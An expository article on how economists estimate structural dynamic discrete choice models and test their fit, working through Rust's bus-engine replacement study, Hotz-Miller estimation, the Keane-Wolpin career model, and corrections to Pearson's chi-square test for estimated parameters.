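# How economists test the fit of structural dynamic discrete choice models

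## What these models assume and how they are estimated

A dynamic discrete choice model describes someone who repeatedly chooses among a few options and considers how each choice will affect the future. Since the 1980s, economists have used such models to explain when couples have children, which occupations people enter, whether inventors renew their patents, and when a bus company replaces an engine. The models are structural, meaning that their parameters describe preferences and constraints. Economists intend these parameters to stay fixed when a policy changes, so a pension ministry could use such a model to predict the effects of a later retirement age before any worker has faced it. A prediction of behavior under conditions absent from the data is called a counterfactual. How far to trust it depends on how well the model fits, and "fit" can mean several things.

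### A worker who may retire

*Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) uses the example of a worker who decides each year whether to keep working or retire permanently, adapted from two earlier studies of pensions. The worker's state is everything that affects this year's decision, namely age, health, marital status, medical costs and the pension rights earned so far. The action is to work or to retire. Flow utility is the payoff from one year's action in a given state. In this example, it rises with consumption (earnings or pension, minus medical bills) at a rate that depends on health, marriage and age, and it falls by a fixed amount in any year spent working. Transition probabilities describe how next year's state depends on this year's state and action, such as how likely a healthy 61-year-old is to be ill at 62, or how much another year of earnings adds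 to the pension.

The worker does not know the future, but economists usually assume that the worker knows the true probabilities of what might happen, such as a change in health next year. Researchers can then estimate those probabilities from what happened to people in the data, without asking them what they expected. The last part of the model is the discount factor β, the weight on next year's value relative to this year's. At β = 0 the worker considers only the current year, and at β = 0.95 a benefit ten years away counts for about 60 percent as much as the same benefit today.

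The worker chooses so as to maximize expected discounted utility over the rest of life. That looks like a choice among a vast number of contingent plans, but the Bellman equation reduces it to a comparison made one year at a time. Write $V(s)$ for the value of being in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Then

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{U(a,s)+\beta\sum_{s'}F(s'\mid a,s)\,V(s')\Big\}$$

where $U(a,s)$ is flow utility and $F(s'\mid a,s)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The expression in braces is the value of an action: what it pays now, plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. If life ends at a known age, the researcher works backward. In the last year there is no future, so $V$ is simply the better of the available flow utilities; that supplies the values needed for the year before, and so on back to the earliest age at which the worker may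 retire. A firm that expects to run indefinitely has no last year. There $V$ stands on both sides of the equation, and the researcher feeds guesses into the right-hand side until the guess stops changing.

### What the worker sees and the researcher does not

If the researcher recorded everything the worker knows, the equation as written would imply that any two people in the same state make the same choice, barring ties. In real data, they do not. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, accounted for the differences by putting an error term inside the decision problem. He argued that adding it to the predicted choice, as a statistician might, is internally inconsistent, because the theory describes someone who optimizes, while the error term describes someone who departs from the optimum at random. In his approach, the state has two parts: $x$, which the researcher records,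 and $\varepsilon$, a set of taste shocks, one for each option, which only the worker sees. For example, a worker who appears healthy may retire early for a reason that no survey asked about.

Two assumptions make this workable. Additive separability lets the shock enter flow utility as a plain sum, $U(a,x,\varepsilon)=u(a,x)+\varepsilon(a)$. The price, as Aguirregabiria and Mira point out, is that people in the same recorded state cannot differ in how much an extra dollar of consumption means to them, so the model cannot explain differences in retirement that way. Conditional independence restricts how the state evolves:

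$$p(x',\varepsilon'\mid x,\varepsilon,a)=q(\varepsilon'\mid x')\,f(x'\mid x,a)$$

Researchers assume that today's shock has no direct effect on next year's recorded state and affects next year's shock only through that state. For example, a spell of bad health that the survey missed may make a worker retire this year, but it cannot by itself worsen the worker's recorded health next year. Rust conceded that this was "a strong assumption", and many later applications go further and make the shocks fully independent over time. The assumption makes the problem much smaller, because the researcher can average out the shocks and solve for a value function $\bar V(x)$ over recorded states alone.

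The last step is to choose a distribution for the shocks. Nearly everyone who works in this framework with more than two options picks the type 1 extreme value distribution, independent across options, because the averages then have exact formulas. With shocks centered on zero,

$$v(a,x)=u(a,x)+\beta\sum_{x'}f(x'\mid x,a)\,\bar V(x'),\qquad \bar V(x)=\log\sum_{a}e^{v(a,x)}$$

and the choice probability, meaning the probability of an option given the recorded state, takes the logit form:

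$$P(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{v(a,x)}}{\sum_{j}e^{v(j,x)}}$$

The spread of the shocks sets the unit of measurement. If working and retiring are worth the same, half of the workers in that state keep working, and if working is worth one unit more, 73 percent do. A static logit model has the same formula with $u$ in place of $v$. If actions had no effect on future states, the discounted term would be the same for every option and cancel out, which would reduce the dynamic model to the static one.

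Assuming that the shocks are independent across options is not very restrictive when there are only two options. With more options it can be implausible, since an unrecorded illness would make both office work and manual work less attractive. The exact formulas no longer apply in models that allow for correlated shocks, so researchers have to compute the averages by simulation.

### Solving the problem at every trial value

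Estimation means finding the parameters of flow utility under which the observed choices are most probable. Because of conditional independence, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data) splits into a sum of $\log P(a\mid x)$ terms for the choices and a sum of $\log f(x'\mid x,a)$ terms for the movements of the state. Researchers usually estimate the transition probabilities first, from the second sum, which requires no dynamic programming, and then hold them fixed while estimating utility. They usually take the discount factor β as given, as *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Oğuz and Bray, 2026) does. Choice data alone generally cannot determine β.

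Rust's nested fixed point algorithm is the direct way to do the rest:

1. Pick trial values for the utility parameters.
2. Solve the Bellman equation at those values, by backward induction or by iterating to a fixed point.
3. Convert the resulting values into logit choice probabilities and compute the likelihood of the observed choices.
4. Move the parameters in the direction that raises the likelihood, and return to step 2 until they settle.

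The fixed point is nested inside the search, which gives the method its name. The method yields the maximum likelihood estimator, which in large samples is as precise as any other if the model is right. It is also slow. On an IBM PC in 1987, one evaluation of the likelihood took Rust about four minutes for a problem with 90 discrete states and some 16,000 monthly observations, and a search needs many evaluations. The likelihood may also have more than one peak, so a careful researcher repeats the search from several starting points.

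### Reading values off choice frequencies

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, found a way round most of this labor. The people in the data have already solved their own decision problems, and their choices carry the answer. Hotz and Miller proved that the mapping from value differences to choice probabilities can be inverted, for extreme value shocks and for other well-behaved distributions too. In the logit case the inverse is just the log-odds:

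$$\log\frac{P(\text{work}\mid x)}{P(\text{retire}\mid x)}=v(\text{work},x)-v(\text{retire},x)$$

If 80 percent of people in a given state keep working, the average person there values working about 1.39 units (log 4) more than retiring. The researcher can calculate this difference from the observed share who work, before specifying a utility function.

A value difference is not yet a utility, because it mixes this year's payoff with the future. But the same inversion also gives the future term. Rearranging the logit formula yields

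$$\bar V(x')=v(\text{retire},x')-\log P(\text{retire}\mid x')$$

Because retirement is permanent, $v(\text{retire},x')$ is just the discounted stream of utility from living on the pension, with no further decisions to model. The term $-\log P(\text{retire}\mid x')$ is the value added by the option to keep working. It is 0.05 where 95 percent of people retire, which makes the option nearly worthless, and 1.61 where only 20 percent do. Once this expression is substituted into the formula for $v(\text{work},x)$, the comparison contains only parameters to be estimated and numbers the researcher can take from the data, so estimation is close to an ordinary logit regression. Hotz and Miller applied the method to contraceptive choice among married couples, where sterilization is the permanent choice.

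In the lecture notes *Chapter 4. Conditional Choice Probability (CCP) estimation*, Llull shows that the same shortcut works whenever some action ends the problem or resets it, as replacing a bus's engine resets its mileage. Other problems require choice probabilities further into the future, or the value of following the observed behavior forever. Oğuz and Bray argue that, contrary to common belief, the Hotz-Miller method still contains a fixed point, because evaluating the likelihood requires the value of a policy. That policy has already been estimated from the data, which makes the problem much easier. When utility is linear in its parameters, the researcher can do the fixed-point calculation once, in advance. Oğuz and Bray's estimator extends this advantage to utility functions of any form, including neural networks, and they report that running it from 1,000 starting points takes only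 7.7 times as long as running it from one.

The Hotz-Miller method works poorly when data are thin. With many states and few people in each, the observed choice frequencies are noisy, and because they enter the formulas nonlinearly, the noise biases the estimates. Llull reports a student replication of Rust's bus-engine study, with β fixed at 0.99, in which the two methods gave almost the same replacement cost for one group of buses (11.87 and 11.76) but disagreed about the cost of mileage. The nested fixed point estimate was 5.02 with a standard error of 1.40, while the estimate from choice frequencies was −4.99 with a standard error of 22.49, too large for the estimate to be informative. One remedy is to compute new choice probabilities from the first estimates, re-estimate, and repeat. Aguirregabiria and Mira note that if this procedure converges, the result solves the same likelihood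 equations that the nested fixed point algorithm solves.

The estimation method also affects how one should check fit. Hotz and Miller's shortcut computes choice probabilities using future behavior estimated from the data, so these probabilities can match observed choices even where the model would predict them poorly if it also generated the future behavior. A more demanding check solves the full model at the estimated parameters and compares its predictions with the observed choices.

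### People who differ in lasting ways

Some differences between people persist from year to year but are not recorded in the data, such as how much a worker likes their job. Temporary shocks cannot account for these differences. The standard approach assumes a few unobserved types of people, each with its own utility parameters, and estimates the share of each type along with the other parameters. A person's likelihood is then a weighted average of the likelihoods under each type, and the researcher has to solve the dynamic program once per type. Unobserved types also complicate the first step of the Hotz-Miller method, because simple frequencies mix the choices of different types and so cannot give the choice probabilities for each one. Current methods weight each person by the probability of belonging to each type and update those weights during estimation.

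To simulate the model, the researcher draws a type for each simulated person from the estimated shares (which may depend on the person's starting state), draws taste shocks for the first year, and finds the best action for that type. The researcher then draws next year's state from the transition probabilities and repeats the process with new shocks. Averaging over thousands of simulated people gives predicted choice frequencies to compare with the observed ones.

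Types matter because people may repeat last year's choice either because it changed their situation or because they were always inclined to make it. A temporary subsidy has lasting effects only in the first case. Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, estimated household demand for cola with up to ten types. Leaving the types out lowered the estimated response to a price change by up to about 85 percent, and the estimated compensation that households would need for a soda tax by up to about 90 percent. These figures compare the simpler model with the richer one, not with the outcome of an actual tax, so they measure how much the assumption matters rather than how wrong the simpler model is.

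### Fit, identification and prediction

A researcher who has estimated a retirement model by either method can ask three questions about it. Does it reproduce features of the data, such as the peak in American retirements at age 65? Are its parameters identified, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind would determine them uniquely? Does it accurately predict what workers would do under new conditions, such as a three-year delay in benefits?

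Good fit, identified parameters and accurate forecasts do not guarantee one another. Todd and Wolpin (2020), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, give an example in which single mothers decide whether to work, and a government runs a randomized trial of a welfare benefit for those who do not. Some eligible women might decline the benefit because they feel a stigma in taking it. A researcher who estimates the model only on the control group, which was never offered the benefit, cannot learn the size of this stigma. Any value fits the control group equally well, but each implies a different number of women taking the benefit, so the model could fit perfectly and still forecast badly. Identification does not guarantee good fit either, since the data can single out the best parameters of a poor model.

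Observed choice frequencies reflect the rules people faced when they chose. Hotz and Miller noted that researchers can use these frequencies to predict a person's behavior under new rules only if someone else in the data already behaves as that person would under those rules. Otherwise, researchers must solve the dynamic program again, and the prediction depends on the utility function and β.

Todd and Wolpin distinguish three ways researchers assess a model's validity. One is to check robustness by re-estimating the model under other assumptions and seeing whether the conclusions hold. This used to be too slow for all but small models, but faster estimators have made it more practical. They also make it easier to keep revising a model until it matches the data, which is known as specification search or data mining.

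Researchers also examine within-sample fit, the agreement between the model and the data used to estimate it. They simulate choices at the estimated parameters and compare them with the actual choices, by eye or with a formal test such as Pearson's chi-square, adjusted for the number of estimated parameters. Todd and Wolpin warn that such tests are more likely to accept the model after a specification search, because the researcher has already discarded the versions that failed.

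The remaining approach uses a holdout sample, data that the researcher keeps out of estimation and then tries to predict. If the holdout sample is a random subset of people who faced the same rules as everyone else, the test mainly detects overfitting. Todd and Wolpin put more weight on randomized trials, in which the treatment changes the decision problem and random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in their unobserved characteristics. The researcher estimates the model on the control group, then uses it to predict the treatment group's choices under incentives that nobody in the control group faced.

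## Likelihood comparisons and the bus-engine model

Economists can judge fit by comparing the highest likelihoods that different models reach on the same data. Rust's study of bus engines relies on such comparisons throughout. It is small enough to follow in detail because it has one decision-maker, two options and one recorded state variable.

### Zurcher's decision

Harold Zurcher managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, for each bus, he could keep the engine and pay for its upkeep, or install a rebuilt one, which cost several thousand dollars and brought upkeep back down. He gave Rust his records on 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated the model on the 104 newest, of which 67 were from model years 1979 to 1983 (groups 1 to 3) and 37 were from 1975 (group 4). This sample has 8,156 monthly observations.

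The state $x$ is the mileage since the last replacement, in 90 bins of 5,000 miles. Flow utility is the negative of cost:

$$u(\text{keep},x)=-c(x),\qquad u(\text{replace},x)=-RC-c(0)$$

Here $RC$ is the cost of a replacement and $c(x)$ is the expected monthly operating cost at mileage $x$. Operating cost includes the goodwill that Zurcher thought the company lost when a bus broke down. Only the rise in operating cost with mileage affects the decision, so Rust set $c(0)=0$.

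Without taste shocks, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage. Zurcher replaced engines in groups 3 and 4 at mileages from 121,300 to 387,300, which could not happen under that policy. In this model, the shocks represent things like a driver's complaint or a full workshop.

When $c(x)$ is a straight line, the estimated replacement cost is 11.73 units for the newer buses and 10.08 for the 1975 buses. Rust used the company's actual replacement costs to convert these units into dollars. He estimated that monthly operating cost rises by 3.75 dollars for every 5,000 miles on a newer bus and by 1.70 dollars on a 1975 bus. This would explain why Zurcher replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles sooner on average, even though each replacement cost about 25 percent more. Rust could not test this explanation because he had no records of operating costs to compare with the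 estimates.

### The likelihood ratio test

Suppose one model is a special case of another, obtained by fixing some parameters or setting them equal. The general model can never fit worse, so the useful question is whether it fits better by more than chance would allow. The likelihood ratio statistic is

$$LR=2\left[\ln L(\hat\theta_{\text{general}})-\ln L(\hat\theta_{\text{restricted}})\right]$$

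where each $\hat\theta$ is the maximum likelihood estimate for that model. If the restrictions are true and the sample is large, $LR$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of restrictions. With one restriction, $LR$ exceeds 3.84 by chance one time in twenty, so a researcher testing at the 5 percent level rejects the restriction above that value.

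A simple restriction on Zurcher's model is that operating cost does not rise with mileage. Every bus would then have the same monthly chance of getting a new engine. Zurcher replaced 60 engines in the 8,156 bus-months, a rate of 0.74 percent, and a constant probability at that rate gives a log-likelihood of about −354.5. Letting cost rise linearly with mileage, with β at 0.9999, raises the log-likelihood to −300.25. The likelihood-ratio statistic is about 108 for one restriction, which leaves no serious doubt that mileage matters.

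The level of a log-likelihood is hard to interpret by itself because it depends partly on how the data are coded. When Rust divided mileage into 175 bins instead of 90, the log-likelihood of mileage and choices for the newer buses fell from −2,708 to −3,994, but the predicted replacement probabilities barely changed. The log-likelihood fell because the model had to predict mileage movements in more detail. Comparisons are therefore meaningful only between models of identically coded data.

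### Can the buses share one set of parameters?

Pooling all four groups provides more observed replacements, but it forces the newer and older buses to share a replacement cost, a cost slope and the two probabilities that describe monthly mileage. Rust tested these four restrictions under linear costs and obtained a statistic of 85.5, with a p-value of about $10^{-17}$.

The statistic of 85.5 exaggerates how differently Zurcher treated the two sets of buses. In Rust's tables, about 76.9 of it comes from the mileage part of the log-likelihood, because the company drove the newer buses farther each month. Zurcher's replacement choices contribute the other 8.6 for two restrictions, a p-value of about 0.014. With a cubic cost function, the choices contribute only 5.1 for four restrictions, which is no evidence against pooling.

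Rust also tested whether all 104 buses shared one mileage process, this time against the alternative that each bus had its own. He reported a statistic of 338 for 309 restrictions and a p-value of 0.12, which is hard to reconcile with the 76.9 just mentioned. The likely reason is that he counted three free probabilities per bus, when only two are free because the three must sum to one. With the correct 206 restrictions, the test decisively rejects a shared process, in agreement with the earlier test.

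### An unrestricted benchmark

A model can fit better than all its special cases and still describe behavior badly. To check for this, Rust let $c(x)$ take any value in each of the 90 bins. The predicted replacement probability in every bin then equals the share of engines that Zurcher replaced there, so no model in which replacement depends on mileage alone can reach a higher likelihood. A failure against this benchmark would be evidence against a whole family of cost functions, such as all straight lines.

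On the pooled buses, the log-likelihood is −261.6 for the benchmark and −300.25 for the model with linear costs, so the likelihood ratio statistic is 77.2. Rust's method of counting gives 89 restrictions, for which the 5 percent critical value is about 112. The test therefore does not reject linear costs, or any other cost function he estimated with β at 0.9999.

Passing this test is weak evidence for a model because the test has little power, meaning it is unlikely to reject a model that is wrong. Even a useless free parameter fits some of the noise, which raises the log-likelihood by about half a unit on average. The test statistic is twice the total gain, so with 89 extra parameters a correct linear model would produce a statistic of about 89, with a standard deviation of about 13. A defect that adds 12 points is hard to distinguish from that variation, although 12 points would be strong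 evidence against the model in a test of a single restriction. The myopic version of the linear model (β = 0) also passes, with a statistic of 90.0, even though a direct test rejects it.

The chi-square approximation is doubtful here because there is less than one replacement per bin on average. The same problem affects chi-square tests that compare predicted and observed counts cell by cell. About a dozen bins lie above the highest mileage in the data, where the restrictions cannot lower the model's likelihood. Leaving those bins out lowers the critical value to just under 100, and both versions of the linear model still pass.

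Observing that Zurcher kept a low-mileage engine hardly helps distinguish between models, because almost any sensible model predicts that he will. Most of the information in the 8,156 observations comes from the 60 replacements and from the old engines he chose to keep. Past 300,000 miles there are so few buses that the benchmark's estimate for a bin can be 0 or 1 depending on whether a single bus had its engine replaced. The likelihoods of the cubic and quadratic cost functions do not differ significantly, even though the cubic implies a replacement probability that climbs steeply in this range and the quadratic implies one that falls after 350,000 miles.

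Rust therefore chose between cost functions partly on other grounds. He ruled out the quadratic because he did not believe that the probability of replacement could fall as an engine aged. He also showed Zurcher the estimated curves and asked which best represented his behavior. Zurcher picked the curves from the linear and square-root cost functions, in which the probability of replacement levels off at 7 or 8 percent a month. His answer gave Rust information about the mileages with the fewest records, although a manager's opinion of a curve cannot replace observations of his decisions.

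A narrower test, which compares the linear form with the cubic, gives stronger evidence against the linear form when the buses are pooled. The statistic is 7.5 for two restrictions, with a p-value of about 0.024. When the two sets of buses are tested separately, the statistics are 2.7 and 1.4, far too small to reject the linear form. The apparent curvature may therefore come from pooling buses that differ.

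All these models, including the benchmark, assume that mileage is the only recorded information that matters and that the shocks do not persist. Rust checked this by adding last month's decision as a predictor of this month's. Under conditional independence, last month's decision should have no effect once mileage is known. He used a Lagrange multiplier test, which measures how steeply the likelihood rises as the new coefficient moves away from zero. The statistic was 2.0 for the 1975 buses, 8.2 for the newer ones and 21.4 for the pooled sample, against the same critical value of 3.84. Rust suggested that lasting differences between buses caused the two rejections. A model can therefore fit replacement by mileage acceptably and still be wrong about the sequence of decisions on each bus.

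### Forward-looking or myopic?

Ignoring the shocks, a myopic Zurcher would replace an engine only when this month's saving in operating cost exceeded the whole cost of replacement. Rust compared this myopic model with one in which the monthly discount factor, β, is 0.9999. Neither model is a special case of the other. It is still reasonable to treat the comparison as a test of one restriction, because when Rust let β vary, the estimate moved toward 1, where the likelihood was almost flat.

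Under linear costs, the statistic is 4.76 for the newer buses (p = 0.029), 3.75 for the 1975 buses (p = 0.053) and 12.8 for the pooled sample (p = 0.0004). The pooled sample gives the strongest result, but the pooling test rejects combining the two sets of buses. There is still evidence against myopia without pooling. If the two sets have separate costs and share only β, their statistics add up to 8.5 (p ≈ 0.004).

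The conclusion depends much more on the shape of the cost function. The following comparison uses the log-likelihoods Rust reported for the choices in the pooled sample.

| Cost function | β = 0.9999 | β = 0 | Twice the difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hyperbolic | −305.61 | −325.70 | 40.2 |
| Linear | −300.25 | −306.64 | 12.8 |
| Square root | −299.31 | −302.70 | 6.8 |
| Hyperbolic plus square root | −298.87 | −301.06 | 4.4 |
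| Quadratic | −297.94 | −299.33 | 2.8 |
| Cubic | −296.52 | −296.41 | −0.2 |
| Unrestricted | −261.64 | −261.64 | 0 |

With a quadratic cost function, the evidence against myopia is no longer significant, and with a cubic one, the myopic model fits very slightly better. Both kinds of manager become more likely to replace an engine as it ages, the forward-looking one because many months of somewhat higher costs lie ahead and the myopic one because this month's cost is already very high. With a linear cost function, the two models are distinguishable because the myopic model's replacement probability passes 20 percent a month at 450,000 miles, while the forward-looking model's levels off at about 7 percent. If the cost function can curve, the myopic model's probability can level off too. The test therefore rejects only the combination of myopia and linear costs, and Rust acknowledged that nobody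 can infer β without prior knowledge of the utility function.

Rust dismissed β = 0 because it implies absurd costs. In the forward-looking linear model, a newer bus at 300,000 miles costs about $225 a month more to operate than one with a fresh engine. Converting the myopic estimates in the same way gives a difference of roughly $7,500 a month. The argument is good, but it depends on knowledge of bus maintenance that the likelihood does not contain.

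Even with linear costs, the data provide very little information about how patient Zurcher was. Changing the monthly discount factor β from 0.9999 to 0.98 made a negligible difference to the likelihood, although a dollar received a year later is worth almost a full dollar under the first value and 78 cents under the second. A higher replacement cost and a lower β both delay replacement, so a lower estimate of the replacement cost can offset a lower β.

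The choice of β matters when prices change. For the 1975 buses, on which the direct test narrowly failed to reject myopia, Rust calculated how many engines Zurcher would replace each year at different prices. The myopic and forward-looking models predict the same number at the price Zurcher actually paid, $4,343 in parts, but different numbers at higher or lower prices, with the myopic model much more sensitive to price.

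### Later work on the same buses

In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2023) re-estimated the linear models and found that the original program rounded up where it should have rounded down when coding mileage. This misstated how far a bus had traveled in the months when Zurcher replaced its engine. Correcting the error lowered the log-likelihoods of the myopic and forward-looking models almost equally, by about 17 units for the newer buses and 13 for the older ones. The three test statistics became 4.76, 3.79 and 12.94, so the coding error does not explain the rejection of myopia under linear costs. The replication keeps the linear cost function, so it does not show whether the result is sensitive to that choice.

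Other researchers have relaxed assumptions that every model in the original comparison shared. Larsen, Oswald and colleagues (2012), in *A test of the extreme value type I assumption*, could not reject the usual distribution of the taste shocks in most specifications of the bus model, but with only 60 replacements in the data, this result gives the assumption at most weak support. *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (2024) analyzes the same data with a model that allows Zurcher to be averse to risk and does not require his utility to be a discounted sum of separate monthly payoffs. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) drops the assumption that he reconsidered each engine exactly once a month and estimates how often he did so. In this model, a manager may replace few engines because replacement is expensive or because he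 seldom considers it.

Persistent shocks are a more serious concern, given the test on last month's decision. An engine that is unusually costly this month will probably be costly next month too. Norets (2009), in *Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Serially Correlated Unobserved State Variables*, developed a Bayesian method that allows for this persistence, and reported that ignoring it led to serious errors in experiments on the bus model and a model of medical care. For the bus data, the likelihood can require integrating over more than 200 unobserved values at once, so Norets used simulation to avoid computing it directly.

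The small number of engine replacements also limits models that give each bus its own permanent characteristics. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) uses an estimator that makes no assumption about how these characteristics vary across buses. The estimator can use only buses with at least one replacement, which excludes 45 of the 104. Of the 59 that remain, 58 had their engine replaced exactly once.

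## Comparing predicted and observed choice frequencies

A log-likelihood summarizes a model's fit in one number, which does not show where the model goes wrong. Researchers therefore usually also tabulate simulated and observed choices by age or state. These tables can show, for instance, that a model underpredicts college attendance or predicts retirement two years too early.

### The careers of young men

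In *The Career Decisions of Young Men*, Keane and Wolpin (1995) asked whether a model that imposed every restriction of economic theory could still match the school and work choices of young American men. They concluded that a "suitably extended" model of investment in human capital (the skills people gain from schooling and work) fits school attendance, occupations and wages very well. The study appeared in a journal in 1997 and became a standard reference for models of this kind.

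*Structural models for policy-making* (2021) re-estimates the model on the original data. The sample has 12,359 yearly observations of white men from a national survey who turned 16 between 1977 and 1981. The number of men falls from 1,373 at age 16 to 256 at age 26 because some dropped out of the survey or have missing records, and because the youngest were only about 22 when the data end in 1987.

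Each school year from age 16 to 65, a man in the model chooses among blue-collar work, white-collar work, the military, school and staying at home. Work pays a wage that depends on his schooling and experience, and has a non-monetary value, which can be negative. School also has a non-monetary value, minus tuition after high school. Each man belongs to one of four unobserved types, which differ in their endowments for each option. The yearly shocks are normally distributed, may be correlated across options and are independent across years.

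That independence makes it hard to explain why people who leave school tend to stay out. If nothing else linked one year's choice to the next, a man who left because of one bad shock could return the following year as easily as if he had never left. The model therefore includes a cost of re-enrolling, which differs before and after high school graduation. It also lets last year's choice affect this year's payoff from work. These additions are mainly meant to explain sequences of choices, so a table of choices by age tests them only weakly.

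The re-estimated model has 88 parameters, including the discount factor β. The estimate of β is about 0.94, which implies that men discount the future by about 6 percent a year. An extra year of schooling raises white-collar wages by about 6 percent and blue-collar wages by about 2 percent.

*Structural models for policy-making* compares observed men with 10,000 simulated men and reports overall agreement in average wages and in the share doing blue-collar work at each age. Among the observed men, about 86 percent are in school at 16. The share at home peaks at roughly 20 percent around age 18, and the share in the military peaks at 8 percent around age 20. By 26, 48 percent are in blue-collar work and 34 percent are in white-collar work.

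This agreement is stronger evidence of fit at 16 than at 26, because sampling error is smaller. At 16, sampling error in the share attending school is just under 1 percentage point, so a prediction that was off by 3 points would be easy to detect. At 26, only 256 men remain in the sample and sampling error in the blue-collar share is about 3 points, so a miss of that size could easily be due to chance.

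The model's forecasts are imprecise despite the match between predicted and observed choice frequencies. At the best parameter estimates, the model predicts that a $2,000 tuition subsidy raises average schooling by 0.65 years, but the predicted effect ranges from 0.15 to 1.10 years across the parameter values in a 90 percent confidence set.

### How to build the predicted table

The researcher has to decide which observed states to use when predicting choices. One method uses each person's actual state every year and predicts only the next choice. The other uses only the starting states from the data and simulates everything that follows, including later schooling and experience.

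The second method is more demanding because errors accumulate. Suppose a model slightly overstates how many men leave school at 17. In a one-year-ahead prediction, this error doesn't affect the predicted choices at 18, because the researcher starts from each man's observed history. In a full simulation, too many men have already left school by 18, so the model also gives them too much work experience and the wrong wages. Errors accumulate in the same way when the researcher forecasts the effects of a new policy, since nobody has observed the later states.

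The simulated histories should also cover the same years as the real ones. If a man is observed only until age 22, the researcher should cut off his simulated counterparts at 22 as well. Otherwise, the frequencies at older ages in the two tables will come from different mixes of men.

Simulation adds random error to the predicted counts, which inflates the usual measure of misfit. With $n$ real people and $S$ simulated ones, the inflation factor is about $1+n/S$ when the model is correct. For 1,373 real men and 10,000 simulated ones, the factor is about 1.14. With only 1,373 simulated men, it would be 2, and a correct model would often appear to fail. Simulating more people solves the problem and takes little computation.

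### Pearson's statistic

To judge whether the gaps in such a table are larger than chance would produce, researchers often use Pearson's chi-square statistic:

$$X^2=\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{(O_k-E_k)^2}{E_k}$$

Here $M$ is the number of cells, $O_k$ is the number of people observed in cell $k$, and $E_k$ is the number the model predicts. Dividing by $E_k$ puts the cells on a common scale, since a gap of 20 people means more where the model predicts 100 than where it predicts 1,000.

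Suppose a model predicts how 1,000 people divide among four options.

| Option | Expected | Observed | Contribution to $X^2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| School | 300 | 320 | 1.33 |
| White-collar work | 200 | 180 | 2.00 |
| Blue-collar work | 400 | 410 | 0.25 |
| Home | 100 | 90 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.58 |

If the researcher fixed the predicted probabilities before seeing the data, $X^2$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $M-1=3$ degrees of freedom. One degree is lost because the counts must add up to 1,000. Since 4.58 is below the 5 percent cutoff of 7.81, the test does not reject the model.

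Now suppose that 10,000 people divide in the same proportions. Every gap is ten times as large and every squared gap is a hundred times as large, so the statistic rises to 45.8, which decisively rejects the model. Yet the model's errors are still only 1 or 2 percentage points. Because every model simplifies, any model will fail the test in a large enough sample, even though almost all would pass in a small enough one. The statistic measures the strength of the evidence against the model, so readers also need the percentages to judge whether the errors matter.

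Pearson's statistic is also sensitive to cells in which the model predicts almost nobody. One person observed where the model predicts 0.02 people adds about 48 to the statistic. Researchers therefore usually merge cells until each has an expected count of at least about five. Merging makes it harder to check the fit for rare choices, which may be the ones a policy concerns.

### Correcting for estimated parameters

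In practice, the researcher estimates the parameters from the same data, which pulls the predictions toward the observed counts. A static logit model with a separate constant for each option is an extreme case. Maximum likelihood sets the constants so that the predicted total for every option equals the observed total, so $X^2$ for those totals is zero however bad the rest of the model is.

The textbook correction subtracts one degree of freedom for each estimated parameter, giving $M-1-p$ for $p$ parameters. As Delgado and Vainora (2023), in *Chi-Square Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Conditional Distributions*, explain, this rule holds when the researcher estimates the parameters efficiently from the grouped counts themselves. Researchers who estimate choice models normally use the individual records instead, which contain more information than the table. Moore (1971), in *A Chi-Square Statistic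 with Random Cell Boundaries*, gives the resulting distribution, which A. R. Roy and G. S. Watson had derived for data without explanatory variables:

$$X^2\;\to\;\sum_{k=1}^{M-1-p}Z_k^2+\sum_{k=M-p}^{M-1}\lambda_k Z_k^2,\qquad 0\le\lambda_k\le 1$$

The $Z_k$ are independent standard normal variables. If all the weights $\lambda_k$ were 0, this would be the textbook distribution with $M-1-p$ degrees of freedom, and if they were all 1, it would be the distribution for fixed probabilities. The correct cutoff lies between the cutoffs from those two distributions.

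With two estimated parameters, the cutoff in the example above lies between 3.84 (one degree of freedom) and 7.81 (three). The statistic of 4.58 falls in that range, so the researcher must calculate the weights to tell whether the model passes.

The textbook rule of subtracting the number of estimated parameters from the number of freely varying counts does not give a meaningful result for a large structural model. A table of five options at eleven ages has 44 counts that can vary freely, while the re-estimated career model has 88 parameters, so the rule would give minus 44 degrees of freedom.

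Differences in recorded characteristics, such as schooling, also complicate the test. If a model gives half of 1,000 people a 0.9 probability of working and the other half a 0.1 probability, it predicts 500 workers. If the data contain 525, Pearson's formula gives 2.5, well below the cutoff of 3.84. But the formula allows for as much chance variation as if everyone worked with probability 0.5, which implies a standard deviation of 15.8 workers. Because these people's choices are more predictable than that, the correct standard deviation is only 9.5. Dividing the squared gap of 625 by the correct variance of 90 gives 6.9, so the test rejects the model.

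The solution is to replace Pearson's simple scaling with an estimate of how much the gaps should vary. If $d$ is the list of observed minus expected counts, the corrected statistic is

$$W=d'\,\hat{\Sigma}^{-}d$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance matrix of the gaps, allowing both for differences between people and for the estimation of the parameters. The superscript denotes a generalized inverse, which is necessary because the counts have a fixed total. $W$ has a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the rank of $\Sigma$, that is, the number of gaps that can vary independently. Delgado and Vainora trace this approach to Heckman (1984), in *The χ² Goodness of Fit Statistic for Models with Parameters Estimated from Microdata*, for which he published a one-page *Erratum* (1985), and to Andrews (1988), in *Chi-Square Diagnostic Tests for Econometric Models*.

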